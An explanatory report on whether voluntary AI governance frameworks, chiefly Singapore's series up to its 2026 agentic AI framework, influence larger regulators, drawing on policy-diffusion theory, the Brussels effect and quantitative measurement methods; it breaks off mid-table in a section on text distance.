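# How Voluntary AI Governance Frameworks Spread Between Jurisdictions

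## What are voluntary AI governance frameworks, and why do small states write them?

A voluntary AI governance framework is guidance on the development or use of artificial intelligence that a government or international body publishes without attaching a legal duty or penalty. Most turn broad principles, such as fairness or human oversight, into steps that a company can follow. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) cites a study in which the United States was the only country with an official document on AI governance as late as 2016. It also reports that by 2023 other researchers had found more than 200 sets of guidelines and policies from public bodies, companies, universities and civil society groups.

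Some of the most detailed voluntary AI governance frameworks come from small technocratic states, meaning states with a small home market and a capable, expert-led administration. Singapore, the leading case, has published AI guidance since 2018, and its ministers often launch it abroad. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" when one jurisdiction's policy choice changes the likelihood or content of another's. Despite the number of launches, it is unclear whether a state of about six million people can influence the major regulators (the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China) in this way through voluntary guidance.

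### Guidance and law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. It classifies software that scores individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Once that part of the Act takes effect, firms that build or use such software will have many duties, including documentation and human oversight. A firm that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

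Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework covers much of the same ground but is not legally binding. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator, describes the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), as "living and voluntary". Firms can adopt only the parts they find relevant. Allen and colleagues call this approach "quasi-regulation", a category between industry self-regulation and direct regulation in which the government tries to influence what businesses do without formal rules. Singapore has no general AI law, and in early 2025 Allen and colleagues saw no sign that one was coming soon.

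### Singapore's series

Singapore launched the first edition of its framework at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 23 January 2019, and the second at the same event on 21 January 2020. The second edition added company examples to every section and new advice on robustness (how well a system copes with bad input) and on making results open to outside checks. It also drew on feedback from EU and OECD expert groups in which Singapore took part. Singapore released it with a self-assessment guide, written with a World Economic Forum centre, that lets firms compare their practices with the framework.

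In 2022 the PDPC and its parent agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), followed with AI Verify, a software toolkit that companies run on their own systems to test them and produce evidence for others. The toolkit contains no ethical standard of its own. Its developers made it consistent with EU and OECD frameworks as well as Singapore's, so that in principle one round of testing could serve several audiences. A non-regulatory body, the AI Verify Foundation, took over managing it in 2023, and the developers later extended the tests to generative AI, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's briefing *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

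Generative AI also got a framework of its own, in draft in early 2024 and in final form that May. The policy database entry OECD's *Model AI Governance Framework* lists its nine dimensions:

- accountability
- data
- trusted development and deployment
- incident reporting
- testing and assurance
- security
- content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from)
- safety and alignment research
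- AI for public good

The PDPC had presented the 2020 text as technology-neutral. Allen and colleagues think the need for a separate document on one technology somewhat undermines that claim.

The latest framework covers AI agents, systems that plan and take actions over several steps with limited supervision. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it a world first. The framework advises firms to limit in advance what an agent can reach and do, keep named humans accountable, use technical controls, and equip users to use the agent responsibly. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with an update on 5 June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records feedback from more than 60 companies. The agency added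 risks that arise when many agents interact, and more practices against automation bias, the habit of over-trusting a system that has worked well so far. One such practice is tracking how often human reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond.

On 14 October 2026 IMDA added a starter kit for testing AI agents and named the first five companies accredited to test other firms' AI. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, counts the kit among several tools meant to build Singapore's global reputation as an AI safety testbed. The series has thus moved from written advice towards tests and accredited testers. Because a foreign agency can adopt a test without adopting a policy, this shift matters for Singapore's influence abroad.

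### What a lender would have to do

Suppose a lender trains a machine learning model on its past loans and uses it to accept or refuse new applicants. All four areas of the 2020 framework include guidance that applies to this lender.

For internal governance, the lender should decide who is responsible for the model at each stage and include the model's risks in its existing risk management. Staff need training that fits their roles. A customer relations officer who takes a call from a refused applicant doesn't need to understand the mathematics, but should know the system's limits well enough to tell when to bring in a specialist. The PDPC gives the example of Mastercard, which scores each AI project for risk and sends only the high-risk ones to a council of senior managers.

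The lender then has to decide how much a human takes part in each decision. The PDPC describes three options. A human in the loop must approve every decision, a human over the loop supervises and can step in, and with a human out of the loop the system decides alone. The firm chooses by placing the decision on a two-by-two matrix of the probability and severity of harm. An online shop that recommends food falls in a low-severity box and can automate fully. Grab, a ride-hailing company, also automates, since it allocates over 5,000 trips a minute and a poor match does little harm. The PDPC does not place loans on the matrix, so the lender makes that judgment itself and ideally records its reasons. A wrongful refusal could be serious for the applicant, though a lender might answer that it can reverse one, and reversibility is among the other factors the PDPC lists.

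Operations management, the longest area, concerns the data and the model. The lender should know where its data came from, look for groups that are missing or badly represented, and use separate data for training and testing. It should also check whether the model systematically disadvantages some group of applicants. In one of the PDPC's case studies, pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, applies the American "four-fifths rule", under which a model that selects 50 of 100 men must select at least 40 of 100 women. A lender could apply the same test to its approvals. It should also be able to explain results, and the PDPC suggests doing so with a counterfactual such as "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

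The last area is communication. The PDPC encourages the lender to tell applicants that it uses AI and that a poor credit rating may lead similar lenders to refuse them too. The lender should also tell applicants that they can reverse the decision with more evidence of their creditworthiness, and give them a way to correct their data. Where a fully automated decision has a material effect on someone, the PDPC considers it reasonable to offer human review.

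If the lender ignores these recommendations, the framework imposes no fine or inspection and gives a refused applicant no rights. Other law still applies, including the Personal Data Protection Act and claims in contract and negligence, and the PDPC warns that following the framework does not amount to complying with that law. Following the framework does give the lender a way to show customers, or a regulator who asks, that it took reasonable care.

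Lenders and other financial firms also answer to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. MAS published AI principles for the sector in 2018. On 7 October 2026 it issued more extensive guidelines for all financial institutions, which take effect in two steps, in October 2027 and October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). They call for clear accountability, management of risk across the life of a system, and control of risks from third-party AI, among other things (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*). Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but MAS says that how well a firm observes its guidelines can affect the firm's risk rating. The 2026 guidelines are therefore only barely voluntary, and a bank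 would be unwise to treat them like the 2020 framework.

### Why a small state chooses this form

Singapore writes voluntary frameworks partly because IMDA both regulates the digital industry and has a statutory duty to develop it. Allen and colleagues think this double role has probably suited Singapore's consensual way of making rules. Companies provide case studies and engineers to an agency that is also trying to help them grow. Apple, Google, Microsoft and several banks are among those the PDPC thanks for feedback on the 2020 text. The growth mandate could also give the agency a standing reason to prefer advice to rules. Allen and colleagues do not make this claim, but they do question whether voluntary compliance will provide enough accountability as generative AI spreads.

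Market size also matters. The EU can make foreign firms follow its rules because few would give up some 450 million consumers. Singapore's market is too small for that, and a strict local rule might lead some suppliers to skip the country. Singapore also imports most of its technology from places whose rules already conflict. Allen and colleagues suggest that soft guidance helps it avoid a direct clash with the American, European or Chinese approach, and perhaps lets it lead a region with many small and medium-sized jurisdictions in the same position.

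Governments can also write voluntary frameworks quickly. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. In that time, Singapore built AI Verify and wrote a framework for generative AI, a technology that troubled the Act's drafters because they had organised the law around systems with specific purposes. Singapore later released version 1.5 of its agent framework four months after the first version. The comparison is a little unfair, since 27 member states had to agree on the Act and nobody had to agree on the guidance. Singapore is also not slow to legislate when it wants to, as Allen and colleagues point out. The greater advantage of voluntary guidance is therefore probably that mistakes cost firms less, because no firm has spent millions complying with a paragraph that the next version drops. The choice is not permanent either.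 *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports that the government is reviewing its safeguards for AI agents, and *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports Teo's view that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's.

Finally, small states use voluntary frameworks to advertise themselves. Allen and colleagues interpret the 2019 launch of Singapore's framework in Davos as a message that the country was open for business and claiming an early place in AI governance. A binding statute would have conveyed that message less well to the firms Singapore hoped to attract.

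Other small jurisdictions have written similar texts. Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates, issued AI ethics principles and guidelines in early 2019, with a self-assessment tool for developers. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter of July 2020 is a set of commitments that government agencies sign about their own use of algorithms. It would not apply to a private lender, but it includes a matrix of likelihood and impact much like Singapore's. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a model framework in June 2024 for organisations that buy in AI systems and use them with personal data. Its four parts cover governance; risk assessment and human oversight; the management of models and systems; and communication with stakeholders. These are nearly the same topics as Singapore's, in the same order. These similarities may be the result of copying, but risk managers were using likelihood-and-impact matrices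 long before any of these texts existed, and a privacy regulator organising the subject from scratch might well arrive at similar headings.

### What people claim for Singapore's texts

Claims that Singapore's frameworks shape other countries' rules are easy to find, but they vary a lot in what they assert. *A closer look at Singapore's AI governance framework* (Roy Choudhury, 2021), a journalist's article for civil servants, presents the framework as a model for other governments. According to its picture caption, "many countries" look to the framework when writing their own, but the article names none of them. It also quotes Achim Granzen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who observed that Singapore's risk-based approach aligned with the EU's new draft but did not suggest that either had caused the other.

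In *Singapore solved the AI governance paralysis. Here's how*, an opinion piece in GovInsider, Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, calls Singapore's 2026 agent framework a "strategic blueprint" for governments with few resources. His praise carries some weight because he has no obvious stake in Singapore's reputation. But his advice to other governments is not evidence that any of them has followed it.

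Allen and colleagues, who write from Singapore Management University, argue that Singapore has already influenced the guide to AI governance and ethics that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published in early 2024. They cite the overlap in content and Singapore's leading role in ASEAN's digital policy, but add that parts of the approach may not transfer well even to neighbouring countries. None of these writers identifies a provision in EU, American, British or Chinese rules that exists because of Singapore.

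Much of the disagreement here comes from confusing two claims. The strong claim is that the major regulators' rules would be different if small states had never published these texts. The weak claim is that larger regulators use words, tools or agenda items from the texts. If a British agency adopted the phrase "human over the loop" from Singapore's framework, the weak claim would be true of that phrase. The strong claim would also require that the agency would otherwise have set a different standard of oversight, or set it at a different time.

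The weak claim is also much easier to check. A researcher can look for borrowed wording, citations, or a crosswalk (a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another). To check the strong claim, the researcher has to judge what the larger regulator would have done anyway, which no document records directly. The two claims differ in kind, because one country's experience can change another's rules without any borrowed wording. For example, a regulator might study Singapore's experience, conclude that guidance was enough, and drop a planned statute.

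## By what routes could one government's framework change another's?

A regulator might drop a planned statute because of evidence from Singapore's experience. It might instead do so because of lost business, another government's prestige, a threat, or years of meetings with the same foreign officials. A small state with a voluntary framework has a fair chance of influencing other governments by some of these routes and almost no chance by others.

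Political scientists worked out most of the routes by studying how free markets and democracy spread in the late twentieth century. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) describe four: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. They set these against a null hypothesis that each government decides alone, in response to its own conditions. Similar policies are not enough to reject that hypothesis, because a price shock or a new technology can push many governments the same way at once. Gilardi (2016) similarly distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from growing similarity between policies, which is an outcome. Such similarity may prompt a study of diffusion but cannot replace one. AI is a difficult case because regulators around the world faced ChatGPT in the same winter.

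### Learning and competition

One government learns from another when evidence about the other's policy changes its own beliefs. With a voluntary framework this takes many steps. If Singapore publishes guidance, for example, enough firms must follow it to have an effect, and somebody must measure that effect. Officials abroad must then hear about the result, judge that it would carry over to their own country, and change a rule they would otherwise have kept. Simmons and colleagues distinguish learning about means from learning about ends. A British regulator could learn about means by finding that a self-assessment form catches biased lending models, or about ends by coming to think that refused applicants deserve an explanation.

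In the strictest version of the theory, officials update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they think there is a 30% chance that guidance alone makes lenders treat applicants fairly. They then find that Singapore's regulators receive few complaints about lending software. Few complaints are 80% likely if guidance works, but still 60% likely if it does nothing, because refused applicants often don't know that software refused them. The officials' new estimate is 0.3 × 0.8 divided by (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 36%. Now suppose instead that Singapore made lenders report their refusals by group, and that a good report was 80% likely if guidance worked and only 20% likely if it didn't. A good report would raise the estimate from 30% to 63%. Because a voluntary framework doesn't require lenders to report, it produces weak evidence of whether it works.

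Officials also weigh evidence less thoroughly than Bayes' rule requires. They notice striking successes and the countries they already talk to. In the same symposium, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments responded strongly to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it, so they learned only in the direction that economic fashion already favoured.

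Competition can lead governments to copy a policy with less evidence that it works, because they fear losing investment and jobs. One government makes itself more attractive to firms that can move, some firms move or threaten to, and rival governments follow. Simmons and colleagues point out that this happens even if the new policy does nothing for firms, as long as investors believe it does. A study in their symposium found that developing countries were much more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors legal protection, when their closest competitors for trade and investment had done so.

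An AI company that picked Singapore for its regional headquarters because the rules were light might start the same process. But under the theory, this happens among rivals of similar weight ("among the Davids and among the Goliaths", in the essay's terms). It also depends on a policy affecting business soon and visibly, since governments rarely give up a rule they like to avoid a loss that may arrive in fifteen years. Malaysia or Hong Kong could plausibly worry about losing an AI office to Singapore, but the EU would need to lose a great many before it changed a regulation.

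### Emulation, coercion and socialisation

A government emulates another when it copies a policy because of who has it. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) calls this imitation and distinguishes it from learning, which focuses on the action rather than the actor. A child who avoids the stove after seeing someone get burned is learning, while one who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

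For an AI framework, emulation might begin when an admired government publishes one and a minister elsewhere decides that a modern state should have one too. Officials copy its headings and publish their own text before anyone knows whether the original worked. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described the same habit in organisations. According to the podcast notes in Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, they saw copying as an easy way to handle uncertainty and to avoid standing out for the wrong reasons. A ministry with no AI specialists and a six-month deadline might copy a framework for the same reasons.

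Governments can emulate a policy without putting it into practice. Simmons and colleagues cite research showing that many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but ratification increased welfare spending only in developed countries. The others lacked the money. If a government adopted a voluntary AI framework without following it, this would be harder to spot, because there is no spending figure to check.

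In coercion, a stronger party uses rewards or penalties to get a weaker government to adopt a policy it would otherwise have refused. The International Monetary Fund does this when it lends on condition that the borrower privatises state companies, although some governments welcome such conditions as cover for reforms they already wanted. Simmons and colleagues also describe softer forms. A dominant country may set a standard that others would be worse off ignoring, as with the Basel Accord on banking. It may also change the situation so that others have little choice but to follow, or frame the debate so that only some options look sensible. To prove coercion, a researcher has to identify the stronger party, show that it wanted the policy, and show how it applied pressure.

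The fifth route is socialisation. Officials from two governments sit on the same committees, draft statements together and gradually come to share a view of good policy, which then shapes the rules they write at home. This can happen without any threat and perhaps without any evidence. In *The EU's Digital Footprint*, Zhang (2025) lists socialisation among the mechanisms by which EU data rules spread, and finds that it was the main one in Japan, while competition mattered most in Singapore. Zhang defines socialisation as a one-way process driven by the sender. That definition fits a study of the EU's efforts to spread its own rules, but it is too narrow for a small state's influence on a large one, because the larger state's officials in a working group are usually trying to persuade too.

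### Telling the routes apart

Shipan and Volden showed that researchers can separate some of these routes with enough data. They took the 675 largest American cities and recorded when, between 1975 and 2000, each adopted limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and rules to keep cigarettes from young people. They then built a measure for each mechanism:

- For learning, they used the share of the state's population that already lived under such a law.
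- For competition, they compared the city's population with that of nearby cities that had no such law, where its smokers might go to eat.
- For imitation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city had the law.
- For coercion, they checked whether the state had passed its own law, and whether that law barred cities from acting.

When Shipan and Volden tested imitation alone, a city whose nearest bigger neighbour had a law was three times as likely to adopt one in any given year. When they put all four mechanisms into one model, the imitation effect fell by more than half, leaving the odds of adoption about 58% higher. Much of the apparent imitation had been learning, some of it from that same bigger neighbour. Imitation also faded faster than learning or competition. When they used each measure's value from two years earlier, the imitation effect fell by nearly half, while the other two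 fell by less than a quarter. The strongest effect came from state laws that barred local action, which cut a city's odds of adopting by 94%.

Larger cities learned more from others, worried less about losing business to neighbours and imitated less. Shipan and Volden had expected these results. Larger cities tend to have bigger and more professional governments, which are better at learning. Their varied economies and smaller neighbours leave them less exposed to competition, and they have less reason to imitate because they are already leaders. If national governments behave the same way, Singapore is most likely to influence the EU or the United States by giving them something to learn from, and least likely to do so by being copied out of admiration. That is a large inference to draw from American cities, which share a language and a legal system. Smoking laws were also easy to learn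 from, since researchers could show that they reduced smoking and did not hurt restaurants. Even so, Shipan and Volden measured only the opportunity to learn, by counting the people a law covers, and Singapore's six million people would be a small opportunity by that measure.

Few AI policies will provide 675 cases to study, so researchers usually have to rely on evidence from a single decision. The table lists the main kinds. Its waiting times for learning, competition and emulation follow the smoking study. It takes from Zhang the use of official comparative studies as a sign of learning and unadapted copying as a sign of emulation. Most of the remaining entries are inferences from how each route works.

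| Route | Who adopts first | How long followers wait | How closely they copy | What they cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Any government with results to show, large or small | Months or years, until results exist | Selectively, keeping what worked | Evaluations, official comparative studies |
| Competition | A rival for the same firms or investment | Until business seems at risk; the pressure lasts as long as the rival's policy | Closely on the points firms care about, loosely elsewhere | Investment, costs, the rival's offer |
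| Emulation | A larger or more admired government | Very little; interest soon fades | Almost word for word, with little adaptation | The leader's name, "best practice" |
| Coercion | The stronger party, then those who depend on it most | Until the deadline or the deal | As closely as the stronger party checks | Treaty, loan or market-access terms |
| Socialisation | The members who lead a shared forum | Years of contact | Shared principles and vocabulary, with local detail | Joint statements, working-group papers |

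None of these signs is conclusive. Zhang counts explicit references to a foreign model as evidence of learning, but a ministry can cite a model that none of its staff has read, which would be emulation. Membership of international forums, one of Zhang's signs of socialisation, shows only that officials had the chance to influence one another, and nearly every government with an AI policy belongs to several of the same forums. The routes also overlap. Simmons and colleagues concede that learning gradually becomes emulation once officials take their cues only from countries that resemble their own. Two or three signs of the same route are much stronger evidence than one, especially when the timing also fits.

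### The Brussels effect

The best-known claim about regulatory influence is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Her theory explains why companies often follow those rules where no law requires it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a draft. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies change their products outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which foreign governments change their laws.

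The de facto effect comes from two business decisions. Take an American company that sells software for ranking job applicants. When the EU introduces strict rules for such software, the company first decides whether Europe is still worth the trouble. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere or to maintain a second version for everyone else. The Brussels effect occurs when it stays and sells one version. Siegmann and Anderljung name five conditions that make this more likely:

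- The market is large, and multinational firms serve it.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects.
- The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them.
- Demand and supply don't shrink much when compliance raises prices or lowers quality.
- Running two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

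Whether the last condition holds depends on engineering. A company can easily add a notice, for European users alone, that they are talking to a machine. But if the rules affect how it collects data or trains the model, it has to split the product early in development and pay for two versions of nearly everything. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected a de facto effect for software used to hire and manage workers, and less of one for credit scoring, where markets are already regional and lenders could easily treat European and Asian applicants differently.

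EU rules can spread into foreign law through four channels. Governments may use the EU's text as a blueprint. The EU may promote its rules in international bodies and negotiations. Companies that already comply may lobby their own governments for the same rules, so that local competitors face the same costs. Lastly, the EU may make access conditional, as when it allows personal data to flow more freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Of the mechanisms described earlier, the first channel is learning or emulation, depending on whether the copying government waited for results, and the last is a mild form of coercion. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the first two channels to matter most for AI.

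The EU's rules do not always spread abroad, even though it has 450 million consumers. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) expects the Act to have less influence abroad than the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Many countries lack the experts to apply the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Others may choose not to adopt them, either to develop their own approach or to follow another ally, and companies that find the rules burdensome may lobby against them. Almada and a co-author have also argued that the Act may not be stricter than what other countries could adopt, because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights. If so, the Act does not meet one of Bradford's conditions.

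### What a small state with a voluntary text can use

Singapore meets almost none of the conditions for a de facto effect. A company that dislikes its framework can ignore it and keep selling there. The framework is not legally stricter than foreign law, because it requires nothing. Singapore's regulators have the expertise that Siegmann and Anderljung look for, but they cannot penalize companies for ignoring a voluntary framework. A multinational that wants to avoid the cost of running two versions of a product will build one to the strictest binding rules it faces. If that version also satisfies Singapore's guidance, the guidance is not the cause.

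Without a de facto effect, firms have little reason to lobby other governments for Singapore's rules. The one partial exception is a voluntary scheme, the EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, which invited companies to publish their environmental results. Companies that had taken on the cost allied themselves with environmental groups to spread the standard, and in 1996 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a similar one, ISO 14001. This is the only clear case Siegmann and Anderljung found of firms carrying an EU rule abroad in this way. However, the European Commission could have made the scheme compulsory at any time, which gave firms a reason to take it seriously. Britain had also published its own environmental management standard in 1992, before either text, so the ISO did not depend on Brussels alone for the idea. Companies accredited under Singapore's new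 testing programme might one day lobby in a similar way, but five testing firms would be a small lobby.

Singapore also cannot use coercion. It can offer access to its market and port in trade negotiations, but it cannot credibly threaten the EU, the United States or China over the wording of an AI guideline. Competition may influence its neighbours but hardly affect the major regulators, for the reasons already given.

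The blueprint channel is still available, and Singapore is quite well placed to use it. Siegmann and Anderljung expect governments to copy a text when the subject is already on their agenda, when the text is among the first, and when its writers promote it. Singapore's framework for AI agents came early, covers a subject that worries regulators, and was launched at Davos. It is also short and free, and a government can borrow one paragraph without accepting the rest. These conditions favour the weak claim, that a larger regulator will take a phrase or a checklist from Singapore. They do much less for the strong claim, that Singapore can change a larger regulator's mind, because a large and expert administration will want evidence first, and voluntary frameworks tend not to produce it. Singapore could improve its chances by publishing what happened to firms that used its tests, including those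 that gave up.

A government can also influence other governments' frameworks through international bodies. Singapore's national standards body has one vote in the ISO, the same as China's, although the EU's 27 members have 27 between them. Texts without legal force can become part of binding ones. Almada notes, for example, that the AI Act drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system. Through socialisation, an official from a small state who chairs a working group well may have more influence on such a text than a distracted delegation from a large one. This influence is hard for researchers to trace because the official's contribution disappears into a collective document, and the EU cites the OECD when it later adopts the wording.

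### Could a small state be a broker?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that capable states outside the great powers have more influence than this list of routes suggests. Tran reasons that even developers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs, and that companies and governments have commercial and security reasons to keep models secret. Regulators therefore rely less on understanding the model and more on procedures such as audits, certificates and risk reports. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's systems or promises, so whoever runs trusted procedures can act as an intermediary between them. Tran calls the states that could fill this role "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India.

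Tran calls Singapore's strategy selective alignment. Singapore works with the United States, China and the European Union on separate subjects without joining any camp, and it writes procedures that fit several regimes. On this view, its small size does little harm and may even help, since neither the United States nor China has much reason to fear it. A voluntary text would also suit this strategy, because partners can use it without accepting anyone's authority. This is the best available argument against the idea that influence requires a large market, but it still needs to be checked against the evidence offered for it.

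Most of that evidence concerns what Singapore has or does. Tran mentions its submarine cables, its data centres, its second place in a 2023 ranking of national AI strength, its part in the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, its work with the World Economic Forum and the repeated updates to its framework. None of these is a change in another government's policy. Tran also makes two claims about other parties. The first is that industry consortia have adopted the 2020 framework as a template, but consortia are not governments, and Tran's source is Singapore's own privacy regulator. The second is that Singapore's certificates gain authority across Southeast Asia because so much of the region's data passes through its networks. The sources cited for this are about cables and digital infrastructure, and do not show that a regulator in Bangkok or Jakarta accepts a Singaporean audit.

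The South Korean case is stronger because it involves an actual decision by a major power. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2022, it granted exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Tran links this decision to South Korea's position in the supply chain. But that position rests on chips, including a projected share of more than 60% of the world's memory output, and in 2025 the US government was already signalling that it might withdraw the exemptions. If a country that makes most of the world's memory chips can win only temporary exemptions, a country whose asset is a well-written guideline should not expect much more.

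Tran says that the study does not offer a fully specified causal theory. Better evidence for the broker argument would be an American and a Chinese agency both accepting the same Singaporean test report, or a rule in either country whose drafters took it from a meeting that Singapore convened. Even then, the ideas might not be Singapore's. Singapore built AI Verify to be consistent with EU and OECD frameworks, so a foreign agency that adopted the toolkit might mostly be adopting what the EU and OECD had already written. A broker can also make two frameworks easier to use together, years sooner than would otherwise happen, without changing what either requires.

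## How can influence be told from coincidence?

AI Verify's adopters might really be following the EU and the OECD, and this uncertainty is an example of an old problem in the social sciences. In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor used the marriage and descent customs of some 350 cultures to argue that societies develop through the same stages. Francis Galton objected that many of these cultures might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from a common ancestor, which would leave Tylor with far fewer than 350 independent cases, and in the extreme only one. Social scientists still call this Galton's problem.

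Galton's problem can mislead researchers in two ways. Suppose thirty governments publish guidance recommending human oversight of AI. If most of them copied the OECD's AI principles, a researcher who counts thirty independent judgments will overrate the agreement. A researcher looking for diffusion can make the opposite mistake and read thirty separate reactions to ChatGPT as a chain of influence. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) compares such reactions to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain.

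Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, says researchers must first show that one government's choice affected another's and then work out how. Event-history analysis, text distance and process tracing each help with part of this.

### Event-history analysis

Researchers use event-history analysis to estimate the chance that a government that hasn't yet adopted a policy will do so at a given time. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought the method to the study of policy diffusion in 1990, with a paper on American state lotteries. Their data have one row for each state in each year. The outcome is 0 until the state adopts a lottery and 1 in the year it does, after which the state drops out of the data. Berry and Berry found that states were more likely to adopt when their neighbours had lotteries and when their own finances were poor.

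One way to write such a model is:

h_i(t) = h_0(t) · exp(β·X_i + ρ·Σ_j w_ij·y_j(t−1))

- h_i(t) is the rate at which government i adopts the policy at time t, given that it has not done so before.
- h_0(t) is the baseline rate, which all governments share and which can change over time.
- X_i stands for government i's own characteristics, such as its income or its number of AI firms, and β for the effect of each one.
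- y_j(t−1) is 1 if government j already had the policy one period earlier, and 0 if it did not.
- w_ij is the weight that the researcher gives to government j's choice as an influence on government i. The weights for each government usually add up to 1.
- Σ_j means that the researcher adds up w_ij·y_j(t−1) over all the other governments.
- ρ is the strength of the influence. If it is zero, other governments' choices make no difference.

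The exponential function, exp, turns the sum in the brackets into a multiplier on the baseline rate. If Singapore accounted for 0.4 of the total weight of Thailand's trade rivals (an invented figure), its adoption of a framework would raise Thailand's weighted sum by 0.4. If ρ is 0.5, the sum in the brackets would rise by 0.2, and Thailand's adoption rate would be multiplied by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. A rate of 10% a year would become roughly 12%.

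The result depends heavily on the weights. If the researcher gives equal weight to Thailand's ten fellow members of ASEAN, Singapore's weight is 0.1 and the same ρ multiplies the rate by only 1.05. If only countries with a land border count, Singapore's weight is zero and its framework has no effect on Thailand in the model. Weights based on trade rivals represent competition, and weights based on shared membership represent socialisation. Researchers estimate ρ under each set of weights and see which set best explains the timing of adoptions.

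Weights based on shared borders are the easiest to construct but the hardest to interpret. *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* (Gilardi, 2012) gives the example of two Swiss cantons, Ticino and Valais, which share a border but can hardly compete for taxpayers because the only road between them crosses a mountain and is closed for most of the year. In a study of tax competition, Gilardi and a co-author used commuter flows instead, because people who work in Zurich but live in Aargau can move to the canton with lower taxes without changing jobs.

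Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on diffusion and found that researchers often used the same indicator to measure different mechanisms. They had used geographical proximity to measure learning 10 times, emulation 11 times and competition 3 times, and shared membership of an organisation to measure learning 7 times and emulation 14 times. Only evidence of a policy's success was linked fairly clearly to one mechanism, with 18 of its 21 uses measuring learning. Maggetti and Gilardi conclude that the models used in this research can reliably detect interdependence but are imprecise at identifying the mechanism behind it. They would rather researchers measured one mechanism well than several badly.

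Even the first half of that conclusion seems too strong for AI policy. The baseline rate absorbs only shocks that affect every government equally, and few do. ChatGPT probably alarmed rich countries with large service industries sooner than others, and those countries also belong to the OECD. Unless X_i captures the difference, the model will attribute their similar timing to the forum. Governments that already think alike also tend to join the same forums, which produces the same pattern.

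One way to test for influence is to study pairs of governments and record whether one moves closer to a policy that the other already has. This suits policies with many parts, such as AI frameworks, but *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009) shows that the usual version severely overstates emulation. Early adopters already have the policy, so any later adopter seems to be following them, even if it acted independently. Researchers can also look for outcomes that two mechanisms should affect differently. In a study of gambling on Native American land, *Disentangling Diffusion* reports that learning from other states affected whether a state first allowed it, while economic competition affected both that decision and how far the state later expanded it. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* shows how to infer the ties between governments from the data, so that researchers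 need not rely entirely on weights chosen in advance.

All of these methods need a large number of adoptions. To test how many, Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, examined 83 policies that at least 42 American states had adopted. For each policy, they ran the model on the first few adoptions, then reran it as they added later years. The estimated effect of neighbours changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted. Statistical significance was even less stable. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, the neighbour effect was not significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40, and was significant again at 48.

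Early and late adopters have different motives, so a study of the first ten adopters may not apply to later ones. An early study of medical marijuana laws, for example, concluded that they spread between states with similar ideologies. When the researchers added later adoptions, the effect disappeared. Mallinson and Jansa list AI policy among the subjects worth studying from the beginning, but they warn against drawing general conclusions from an incomplete history, a warning that applies to nearly every study of AI governance so far.

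### Text distance

The event-history model treats adoption as a yes or no, and a government that copies a whole framework counts the same as one that writes its own. Measures of text distance compare the wording itself. One of the simplest is the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − |A∩B| / |A∪B|

Here A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two texts, |A∩B| is the number of words that appear in both, and |A∪B| is the number that appear in at least one. The phrases "assess risk before use" and "assess harm before use" contain five distinct words between them and share three, so the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

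Researchers can also count sequences of words. The phrase "assess risk before use" contains the pairs "assess risk", "risk before" and "before use". Only the last of these also appears in "assess harm before use".

| What is compared | In both phrases | In at least one | Jaccard distance |
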